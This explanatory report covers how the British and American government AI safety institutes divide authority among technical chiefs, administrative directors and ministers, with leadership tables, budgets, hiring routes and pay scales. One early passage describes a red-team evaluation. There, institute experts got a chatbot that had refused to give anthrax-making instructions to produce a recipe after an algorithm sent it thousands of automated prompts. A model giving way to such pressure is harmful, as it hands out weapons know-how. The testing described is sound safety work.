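# How the British and American government AI safety institutes divide authority between technical chiefs and administrative directors

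## The two institutes and the posts at their head

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The British government launched its institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The US government set up its own over the following months within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Much of the institutes' work is pre-deployment testing, which examines AI models before their release and requires the developers' consent.

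Each government staffed its institute with researchers from AI companies and universities and with people who already knew how government works. Few documents describe how the two groups divided authority, but the leaders' names, titles and previous jobs are mostly public.

### What the institutes do

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and that November the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass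 information between companies, governments and researchers. In February 2025 DSIT changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and added a team on criminal misuse (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*).

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, described an evaluation in which four of the institute's experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused when they asked directly, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States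 to get access for testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement.

The American institute does similar tests under a more commercial brief. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, help with voluntary standards, and assessments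 of foreign systems. One recent assessment covered GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The American institute still writes guidance, and seems to have stopped publishing only its assessments of individual AI models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had ceased. Yet NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the institute's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives a person attempting a task.

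The British institute is much larger than the American one. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American institute gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British budget. The Star gives a larger British figure, £360 million, which is presumably a total over several years, since it would cover more than five years at £66 million a year. Headcounts for the British institute are even less precise. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, while *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, a Cooperative AI Foundation notice about a strategist leaving the institute, describes it as growing from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years. The lower number may cover only technical staff, since the institute also employs policy, operations and strategy teams.

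### Why researchers and officials

A government needs people with the right expertise to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and in 2023 few such people worked for any government. According to DSIT's founding paper, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and governments had no way to verify the results. The obvious remedy was to hire from those companies and from the university groups that trained their staff.

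But testing for weapons risk also requires resources that only a state has. The same paper argued that only governments can run evaluations touching national security, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. Someone has to obtain that knowledge from the defence and intelligence agencies, secure a budget, negotiate access with companies and explain the results to ministers. The American list of duties likewise includes both designing tests and coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The British institute describes itself as a start-up inside government that combines the authority of the state with the expertise of the private sector. That description is also a recruiting pitch, but it does explain the theory behind the arrangement.

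### No power to compel

Neither institute began with the legal power to make an AI company hand over a model, and neither had gained it by November 2026. The British founding paper said that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. Three years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it still relied on the goodwill of the leading developers. A day after their article, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law.

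This may change. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 13 October 2026 that ministers intended to amend legislation to deal with AI security threats. Within days the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers would not automatically extend to the institute, and the committee still counted model access as a gap a month later.

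The American institute works through voluntary agreements, as the administration prefers. "We're not going to regulate it," Lutnick said of AI in May 2025, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A 2026 executive order asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require it. The institute has also lacked a firm basis in law because it was created at President Biden's direction, not by an act of Congress. A bill to write it into law and authorise its funding is at an early stage, having been advanced by the House Science Committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

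### Where they sit in government

An institute's sponsoring department is the ministry that houses and funds it and whose minister answers for it. The American institute's sponsoring department has always been the Commerce Department. The institute is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency whose director is also an under secretary of commerce. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that in the autumn of 2026 officials at the institute were asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

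In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the British institute's parent department. The UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* distributed DSIT's functions among other ministries and assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Two days later the government's press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* assigned it more exactly to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines the prime minister's own staff with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. Yet the institute's homepage still described it as a directorate of DSIT in October, and its site's footer still named DSIT at the start of December.

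The government's documents are stronger evidence than the website footer, because they record the decision itself and a footer can easily go out of date. The Cabinet Office has also since published the institute's senior appointments. It is therefore the sponsoring department as of December 2026, though some of the administrative transfer may be unfinished, since both documents say that responsibility "will move" and neither gives a completion date. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce in the new office to direct the government's whole AI strategy. This is a different body from the taskforce of 2023.

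### Kinds of official, kinds of post

A career official is a permanent government employee who stays when the governing party changes. A political appointee is chosen by the government of the day and normally leaves with it. An outside recruit comes from a company, university or charity with expertise that the government lacks, and often plans to stay only a few years. Some at the British institute call their time there a government "tour of duty".

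These labels describe how people came to their posts, not the work they do. The technical chief is a leader chosen for expertise in AI, whatever their formal title. The administrative director runs the institute as a part of government and answers to superiors for it. A career official can be a technical chief and an outside recruit can be an administrative director, and examples of both appear below. Britain's institute also has a chair, an outside figurehead and adviser who ranks above the director.

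### Britain

| Post | Holder | Dates | Job before | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | from 2023 | technology investor and entrepreneur | outside recruit |
| Director | Oliver Ilott | 2023 to August 2025 | deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister | career official |
| Research director | Yarin Gal | from September 2023 | machine-learning academic at Oxford | outside recruit |
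| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | by August 2025, to September 2026 | head of the governance team at OpenAI | outside recruit |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | joined 2024; in this post by mid-2026 | research leader at Google DeepMind, earlier at OpenAI | outside recruit |
| Research director | Christopher Summerfield | joined 2024; in this post by mid-2026 | neuroscientist at Oxford | outside recruit |
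| Interim director | Adam Beaumont | October 2025 to August 2026 | chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | career official |
| Director | Henry de Zoete | from August 2026 | government adviser on AI, start-up founder | outside recruit |
| Chief strategy officer | Nate Burnikell | from August 2026 | deputy director of the institute's research unit | career official |
| Vice-chair | Jade Leung | from the end of September 2026 | the institute's chief technology officer | outside recruit |

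For its first two years, the British institute had a career official, Ilott, working alongside outside scientists from Oxford, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who led the scientific work. Ilott had run the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office and led the strategy team of the government's Covid taskforce, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. The institute's founding paper had promised a search for a chief executive, but its heads since then have been called director or interim director.

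In August 2025 Ilott became interim director general for AI in DSIT, a job whose remit included the institute. His successor, Beaumont, was less purely an administrator. Beaumont had led an AI research laboratory as well as advising on security policy, according to the UK government's *Interim Director*, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* traced his government service back to 2007. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, dated the news of his appointment to 24 October, about two months after Ilott's promotion.

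The arrangement loosened further in the summer of 2026. Beaumont returned to GCHQ and de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute and had founded a company that went through the start-up programme Y Combinator, became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. An outsider now directs the institute, and the career official at the top is Burnikell. But Burnikell doesn't fit the role of administrator neatly either. After working on Covid, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees, he was head of safety in the original taskforce and later set research strategy and led the technical teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

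De Zoete and Burnikell may share the leadership more equally than their titles suggest. The institute's web page for their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) calls them both its "Directors", though this is a single line and could be loose wording.

On the technical side, Leung had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI since August 2025, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer. In October the institute was using its recruitment page to invite expressions of interest in the post of research director. Summerfield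 may be leaving, or the institute may only want another research director. Ilott returned to the centre of government in August to lead the new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

### The United States

| Post | Holder | Dates | Job before | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | special assistant to the president for economic policy | political appointee |
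| Chief technology officer | Elham Tabassi | from February 2024 | NIST's chief AI adviser | career official |
| Head of AI safety | Paul Christiano | from April 2024 | founder of the Alignment Research Center, earlier at OpenAI | outside recruit |
| Head of the institute | name not established | February 2025 to April 2026 | unknown | unknown |
| Director | Collin Burns | a few days in April 2026 | AI researcher, at OpenAI and then Anthropic | outside recruit |
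| Director | Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | earlier head of the Energy Department's Office of Science | former political appointee |
| Acting director | Arvind Raman | from July 2026 | director of NIST; until 2026 dean of engineering at Purdue University | political appointee |

The first American leadership had three parts, while the British had two. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, of February 2024, named Kelly as director and Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly came from President Biden's economic policy staff and was not an AI scientist. She appears to have been a political appointee rather than a permanent official, but this is inferred from her White House job, as the announcements do not give the legal terms of her new one. Tabassi was a technical expert already working inside NIST as an adviser on AI. Two months later, NIST's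 *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* introduced Christiano, an outside researcher, as head of AI safety.

Ilott was the person in the British leadership who knew government from long service and could expect to stay through a change of party. In the American leadership, that description best fits Tabassi, the chief technology officer. Some of the administrative work presumably fell to Mara Campbell, whom the April announcement named acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. The same announcement added a chief vision officer, a senior adviser and a head of international engagement, so seven people shared authority at the top within ten weeks of the first appointments.

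The record is poorest for the period after Kelly left. NIST identified Craig Burkhardt as acting director of NIST itself under the Trump administration, which made him the superior of whoever ran the institute but does not establish that he ran it himself.

In 2026 the post of director changed hands three times. Burns, a technical researcher from the AI companies, held it briefly. Britain has never had a technical researcher as director. The Associated Press reported that the government hired and fired Burns within days in April. Fall, the replacement, had been a senior science official in the first Trump administration, and resigned about three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, wrote that the institute was left without permanent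 leadership.

Arvind Raman was already director of NIST, the agency above the American institute, when he was named to succeed Fall as the institute's head. The headline of Mullick (2026), *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*, makes this sound like an ordinary succession. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its eighteenth director on 6 July, two weeks before Fall's resignation, and in November the Associated Press found him still serving as the institute's acting director as well. He is an engineer by profession, but he heads the institute because he runs NIST.

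## What each post had the formal power to do

Neither government appears to have published terms of reference for the leaders of its institute. In Britain, this is because the institute began inside DSIT and has stayed inside government. Its leaders hold whatever powers their superiors delegate to them, and ministries usually keep those delegations internal. When a ministry creates an arm's-length body, by contrast, the two usually publish a framework document setting out which decisions the body can take alone.

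The best British evidence is therefore a series of job advertisements from 2026, read alongside official biographies and the progress reports of 2023 and 2024. The advertisements are good evidence of who reports to whom, since a new recruit would soon notice a mistake, but weaker evidence of whose view prevails in a disagreement. Some of their grander phrases are there to attract applicants. The American evidence consists mostly of announcements from 2024.

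### The British chain of command

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up but said "it plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce. The permanent secretary, the department's top official, was its accounting officer, and the Treasury applied the same controls to its spending as to the rest of the department's.

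An accounting officer answers personally to Parliament for public money. According to DSIT's statement of its accountability system (DSIT, 2026), the Treasury appoints the permanent secretary as principal accounting officer, who must make sure that the department spends its funds properly and gets value for them. A minister can overrule an accounting officer's objection to a payment only by giving a formal direction. A minister's support alone therefore did not allow the institute's director to commit money.

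A director general, who ran a group of directorates, ranked between the permanent secretary and the director. The institute was in the group for AI and emerging technology, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advertisement from spring 2026 that still used the old name. By then Ilott, the institute's first director, was director general and therefore the second director's superior.

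The director ran the whole institute. The government's page *Adam Beaumont* lists the institute as the interim director's only responsibility. Below the director were the deputy directors. In the civil service, "deputy director" is the grade below director, and people at that grade often head a unit. The deputy director of the research unit therefore served as its head, not as somebody's second-in-command. Workstream leads, who each run a research team, reported to that deputy director, according to *Workstream Lead*, a summer 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute.

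The chair reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, outside this reporting line. In the founding paper, DSIT kept Hogarth as chair and kept the taskforce's advisory board, but assigned neither any decisions.

The chief technology officer, by contrast, was near the top of the management chain. Leung joined in October 2023 and had the title by the spring of 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report. The advertisement for the operations post lists "AISI Director / CTO" as the recruit's superior. The slash could mean that the two managed the post jointly or that either might manage it, but in both cases the chief technology officer had managerial authority over more than research. From August 2025, Leung also reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary in her role as the prime minister's adviser.

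The chief scientist's formal powers are the hardest to establish, because no list of the post's duties has been published. Irving joined in early 2024 as one of three research directors, with Summerfield and Gal (Hogarth 2024, *AI Safety Institute*), and became chief scientist later. The closest thing to such a list is the AI Security Institute's advertisement for a research director, who would lead a team of 10 to 30 people and "shape the organization-wide technical agenda". The advertised post thus carries authority over one team and influence over the others.

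In June 2026 the institute set out a much clearer division of authority when it advertised for a director and a chief research officer together, calling them "equal co-leaders" of about 200 staff. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* assigns policy, national security and operations to the director, and scientific direction, technical capability and research impact to the chief research officer. The institute's *Chief Research Officer* makes the scientist "personally accountable" for its scientific impact. The two would share responsibility for strategy, delivery and reputation. Neither advertisement provides for a disagreement between them, which would presumably have gone to the director general.

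It is unclear whether this design ever took effect. UKTN mentioned no chief research officer when it reported the August appointments of de Zoete and Burnikell. The institute later described the two men as its "Directors", which would fit a shared leadership with Burnikell as chief research officer. But that post required "a significant body of research work in frontier AI", and nothing in Burnikell's official biography suggests he has one.

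The top of the chain also changed when the government broke up DSIT. The press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* says that the new AI Taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, but it doesn't say who the institute reports to. The Cabinet Office's accounting officer is presumably now responsible for the institute's money, though neither the press release nor the government's fact sheet on the changes confirms this.

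### The American chain of command

The American chain of command is shorter on paper, running from the commerce secretary to the director of NIST to the director of the institute. It also has a weaker legal basis, since no act of Congress set up the institute or gave its director any powers. The director could do only what NIST and the Commerce Department allowed. Since July 2026 Raman has directed both NIST and the institute, so the institute's director no longer has a separate supervisor at NIST.

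The Commerce Department published a short description of each leader's duties in 2024. Kelly's comes from NIST's biography *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024). Tabassi's survives in a summary by the law firm Akin, *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The others come from the April announcement that NIST also published.

| Post | Holder | Published duties |
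|---|---|---|
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | executive leadership, management and oversight of the institute; coordination with NIST, the Commerce Department and the rest of government |
| Chief technology officer | Elham Tabassi | leading key technical programmes; shaping NIST's work on research, guidance and safety evaluations |
| Head of AI safety | Paul Christiano | designing and conducting tests of the most advanced models, especially for national security dangers; contributing guidance on evaluations and on reducing risks |
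| Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Mara Campbell | coordinating staff and decisions; designing, carrying out and overseeing operations |
| Chief vision officer | Adam Russell | shaping the vision and strategy, helping to implement them and communicating them externally |
| Senior adviser | Rob Reich | advising the institute; leading engagement with civil society |
| Head of international engagement | Mark Latonero | leading collaboration with other countries on guidance, testing and standards |

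Tabassi's and Christiano's job descriptions overlap most clearly, since both cover AI model evaluations and guidance. Tabassi plausibly oversaw the programmes while Christiano ran the tests within them, because her description uses the words "leading" and "shaping" and his uses "design and conduct". He would only "contribute" to guidance, which suggests that someone else was responsible for the final text. But the descriptions don't show whether Christiano reported to Tabassi or directly to Kelly. Tabassi also had duties within NIST itself, where she had worked before, so she was probably the main link to the agency's permanent scientific staff.

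Kelly's duties overlapped with those of non-scientists. Her "management" and "oversight" of the institute are hard to separate from Campbell's oversight of its operations, and her "executive leadership" from Russell's work on strategy. If the titles carried their usual meaning, Kelly had final authority in both areas. Her only listed technical duty was coordinating with technical initiatives elsewhere. She had the broadest authority of the three main leaders and was the least directly involved in testing.

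### Spending money

In Britain the permanent secretary held the power to spend and delegated it to officials below. The deputy director for talent and operations seems to have exercised much of it day to day. The advertisement compared this official's team to a chief operating officer's. The deputy director had to keep the institute within its annual budget, plan the size of the workforce, support procurement, and secure buildings and computing power, and also sat on the executive committee, the institute's senior management group.

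Scientific staff also had some say over spending. Workstream leads could "develop and oversee a portfolio of externally delivered research" where appropriate, and by June 2026 the institute's Alignment Project had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams. None of the advertisements gives the amount a postholder could commit alone, so the point at which a scientist needed an official's agreement is unknown.

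The institute never had the power to set its total budget. In 2023 DSIT promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, if the institute kept showing that it needed that much money.

None of the seven American descriptions mentions a budget. Campbell's responsibility for operations probably included preparing one, and Kelly's responsibility for management probably included approving it, but both are inferences from the job titles. Formal control of the money presumably stayed with NIST and the Commerce Department.

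### Hiring and dismissing

By 2026, each level of the British institute chose the one beneath it. Ilott's office handled the June vacancies for director and chief research officer. As director, Beaumont chaired the panels for both deputy director posts, and candidates for the research unit had their final interviews with "Director and CTO", which is more evidence that Leung influenced management appointments as well as scientific ones. The institute's talent team made the first selection of candidates for workstream lead.

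The early taskforce had a looser structure. Hogarth, its chair, recalled hiring for it in July 2023 with Nitarshan Rajkumar, an adviser to the technology secretary. Neither man was in the later management line. In practice, Hogarth recruited scientists and announced the research directors, although his formal position was closer to an adviser's.

The British advertisements do not mention dismissal. It presumably followed ordinary civil service procedure, which works through line managers, so the chair would have had no power to remove anyone.

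The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, publicly named all seven of the American institute's leaders, down to the chief of staff and the head of international engagement. This shows that the department treated the whole senior team as the secretary's appointments, but it doesn't prove that she was the legal appointing authority for each post or that Kelly had no part in the choices. The director's tenure was no safer than the others', as Burns's dismissal in April 2026 showed, though it is not established which official ordered it.

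### Instructing staff

Nate Burnikell's time in the research unit is the clearest case of a career official directing scientists. He entered the civil service through an internship programme and then the Fast Stream, its graduate scheme. As deputy director he "set research strategy and led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams", according to his UK government biography. Irving, Summerfield and Leung, who held the senior scientific titles, were outsiders.

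An early 2026 advertisement for temporary cover gives more detail about a post with the same title, the AI Security Institute's *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)*. Two deputy directors jointly led the unit of around 120 researchers, engineers and programme managers, each taking half the teams. The advertised post covered chemical and biological risks, societal resilience, human influence, the science of evaluations and core technology. The other deputy director presumably covered cyber risks, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and control (limiting the harm from systems that do not), since these were the remaining subjects on the institute's list. Burnikell's biography mentions no co-leader, and the advertisement does not mention him. He may have led all the teams at one time and half of them at another.

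The recruit would manage the researchers and "set direction and grip delivery" across the technical work, working closely with the research directors, but did not need to be "a hands-on technical specialist".

This only makes sense if line management and scientific standing are different kinds of authority. A line manager assigns work, sets deadlines, judges performance and decides which team gets the next engineer. Scientific standing gives weight to a person's opinion on whether a method is sound or a result is believable. It also attracts other scientists, and Hogarth used it this way when he invited researchers who wanted to work with the research directors and Leung to apply.

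The chief scientist and the deputy director can disagree. Suppose Irving, the chief scientist, tells a workstream lead that a test of a model's hacking ability is badly designed and needs another month, while the deputy director wants the results on Friday. The lead reports to the deputy director, so formally the deadline stands. In practice, a sensible deputy director without a technical background would hesitate to overrule Irving on the design of a test. The arrangement depends on the two working well together, because the deputy director has the formal power but the chief scientist is better informed about the test.

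Leung was a technical chief with managerial authority of her own, and she helped choose the deputy directors, so Burnikell's role does not mean that officials simply commanded the scientists. If the deputy directors reported to her as the operations deputy did, an outside technical leader managed a career official who managed outside researchers. The research directors also had their own teams, though how these fitted under the deputy directors is unclear.

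Reporting lines are also more reliable evidence of who had the final say than responsibility for "setting strategy", which was spread across several posts. Research directors shaped the technical agenda, workstream leads helped to define it, and the chief research officer was to "own" the technical vision. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, another advertisement from 2026, describes the nine-person strategy team as responsible for "AISI's overall strategic direction".

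In the United States, Kelly's responsibility for management gave her general power to instruct staff, and Campbell coordinated them. Christiano's duty to conduct tests implies that he directed the testers. NIST's announcements do not describe reporting lines below the director, so there is no American equivalent of the evidence on Burnikell.

### Approving publications

In the founding paper, DSIT promised that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public, but did not name the post that would decide what was appropriate. Under the later job advertisements, workstream leads had to get research results to government and the wider community, and the chief research officer would be accountable for the quality and usefulness of the output. Neither description includes a power to withhold a report.

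The most sensitive decisions were made higher up. Just before the Bletchley summit, the British government published a discussion paper on AI risks that included previously classified information. Hogarth attributed this "unusual decision" to the government, not to the taskforce, and no research director could have declassified the material alone. Routine papers probably needed much less approval, perhaps only from a deputy director or the chief technology officer, but no published rule confirms this.

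None of the American descriptions includes the power to approve a publication. The institute's guidance is published as NIST guidance, which suggests that NIST approves it. It is unknown who decided that the institute should stop publishing its assessments of individual models.

### A testing agreement from start to finish

An agreement to test a company's models involves nearly every post described above. One example is the British AI Security Institute's relationship with Google DeepMind. The institute has announced a new memorandum of understanding with the company, though it covers research and not specifically testing. Such memorandums normally record intentions without legally binding either side. The steps below combine the known history of the companies' promises with the duties listed in the job advertisements.

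In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading companies, including DeepMind, had committed to giving the taskforce access to their models. This commitment did not automatically pass to the taskforce's successor, and DSIT said in the founding paper only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute. At the Bletchley summit, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. The institute had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024.

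Under the June 2026 design, both leaders would have handled the detailed negotiation that comes next. The chief research officer was to represent the government "directly with frontier AI labs", while the director was to secure the developers' cooperation and protect the institute's independence. The natural split is for the scientist to settle what access the testers need and the director to settle confidentiality, security and anything a minister might later have to defend. Before 2026 the equivalent pair would have been Leung and either Ilott or Beaumont, though this is an inference from their titles.

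None of the advertisements lists authority to sign agreements among a post's powers. A directorate normally has no legal identity apart from its department, so an agreement with the institute is in substance an agreement with the department. A minister could therefore sign it, as could an official to whom the department had delegated the power. Ministers have at least announced agreements with other governments. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced the partnership with Canada's AI safety institute in 2024, for example. The director is the most likely signatory for a narrow technical agreement, and a minister for a prominent one.

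Once the company provides access, the research unit takes over. A workstream lead's team designs and runs the tests under a deputy director, and the operations team provides computing power and security. Outside organisations may help build the tests; the institute had more than 20 such partners by early 2024. Criminal law also restricts some tests, and no scientific leader can waive it. The strategy team had recently worked on reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking, and to the rules on testing for explicit material. It needed ministers' support for such changes.

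The company then receives the findings and decides what to do about them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-deployment evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. But nobody at the institute, from the chair to the workstream lead, can order a fix or delay a release.

An American agreement would follow a similar path, though fewer of the steps are known. None of the seven published descriptions includes negotiating with companies. The task fits best under Kelly's executive leadership, with Tabassi or Christiano advising on the technical terms. The institute is part of NIST, so its director would presumably have signed under authority delegated by the agency, or left the signing to NIST's director. The 2024 documents clearly assign only the last step, which was for Christiano to design and conduct the tests.

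## Hiring, pay and conflicts of interest

British civil servants are normally hired through fair and open competition, in which a department advertises a post and appoints the best candidate. Many of the British institute's researchers were hired another way, on salaries well above those of officials at similar grades. The US Commerce Department has published much less about how it hired Paul Christiano, the American institute's best-known technical recruit, though his appointment caused a public dispute.

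### British routes into the institute

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how DSIT asked for these exemptions in 2024. DSIT argued that the institute had an urgent goal and needed skills unavailable elsewhere in government. The people it wanted were also used to starting work about a week after applying.

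The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let a department get permission for several appointments of a given type at once, before it knows who the recruits will be. In return, the institute had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hired. The Commission allowed only a small number of appointments at first and raised the limit as the reports came in.

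The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom the institute hired this way, in reports dated April to October 2025. All 15 got 24-month temporary appointments. They include the head of alignment, Benjamin Hilton, the chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers. Pay Band 2 is the director's grade in the senior civil service, but the Commission counts either pay or rank, so the engineers are presumably listed because of their salaries.

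A 2024 AI Safety Institute advertisement for research scientists listed the contract as "Temporary (not fair and open)", for 12 to 24 months. Candidates could expect a coding test to finish within 72 hours, an interview, a take-home test, a second interview to discuss it, and then up to two more interviews. Serving civil servants could join only on loan from their own departments. The institute offered to explore secondments for foreign researchers who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules, borrowing them from their current employer or a third organisation.

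DSIT does not appear to have published how the institute's most senior scientists, Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving, Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, were appointed. Leung arrived in October 2023, before the pilot began, so she must have come by another route. Gal may have been seconded, the usual arrangement for a serving academic, but that is a guess. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute now calls Irving its former chief scientist and Gal its former research director.

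DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) describes the chair as a "ministerial direct appointee", which means that the technology secretary chose him without a competition. Hogarth served an initial term of 18 months and then received a second of about a year, due to end in December 2025.

By June 2026 the AI Security Institute was using open competition to fill its top scientific post, chief research officer. Applicants sent a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates had a fireside chat, a take-home task and an exercise with staff, none of which they could formally fail, and then a panel interview. The institute expected the chief research officer to stay at least one year, while its advertisement for a director asked for three, though neither period was binding. Only the chief research officer advertisement offered an alternative route for candidates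 of other nationalities. These differences suggest that the institute expected good scientists to be harder to find and keep than good directors.

The administrative director and their staff mattered most in getting permission to hire. DSIT had to justify exemptions and account for their use, so a technical chief who had found the right person still needed officials to keep the exemptions available. But officials did not do this work alone. The Civil Service Commission's published account of the pilot quoted Leung, from the institute, as saying "we devised a process" for competing for such people.

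### The American route

Commerce Secretary Raimondo named Christiano as head of AI safety in April 2024. VentureBeat had described the post as "non-political" the month before, which suggests that he joined as a regular federal employee rather than a political appointee. The Commerce Department's announcement gave no salary, contract length or legal authority for the hire, so it is unknown whether the department used a special authority to skip parts of the normal federal hiring process.

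Slightly more is known about the staff below him. Fortune (2025) reported in February that most of the institute's employees were still on probation, the early period of a federal job when an agency can dismiss someone more easily. These employees may have had nominally permanent posts, but a new administration could remove many of them quickly, whereas British researchers on 24-month contracts knew roughly when their jobs would end.

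### What the researchers earn

Britain's AI Security Institute pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance". Its mid-2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists the full pay scale.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 |
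| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 |

The allowance is ordinary pay in most respects, and staff can spend it as they like, but the government makes pension contributions only on base salary. The contribution rate is 28.97%, so a Level 7 researcher gets about £21,000 a year from the employer, compared with about £42,000 if the rate applied to the full £145,000.

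The closest ordinary civil service grade to Levels 6 and 7 is probably Grade 6, just below the senior civil service. The institute has not published a table matching its levels to civil service grades, but the £71,525 base salary falls within the £67,250 to £79,440 range that a December 2024 DSIT staff list gives for Grade 6 managers in its AI policy unit. If the match is right, a Level 7 researcher earns nearly twice as much as a policy official at the same grade.

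Researchers' pay also exceeds the civil service's separate scale for digital and data specialists. According to the AI Security Institute's advertisements, its research posts fall outside that scale because they need deep expertise in frontier AI safety. This is a second exemption, after the one from open competition, and the government has not said who approved it. The Treasury was probably involved, since the institute expected its deputy director for talent and operations to be comfortable "navigating Treasury processes".

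Pay negotiations were still going on in July 2026. The AI Security Institute advertised for an official, the *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, to gather evidence on market salaries, work on the technical allowance and prepare the case for individual senior pay deals. It called these tasks "top priorities" for its director and technology chief. The post paid £44,620, less than a third of what a Level 7 researcher earns.

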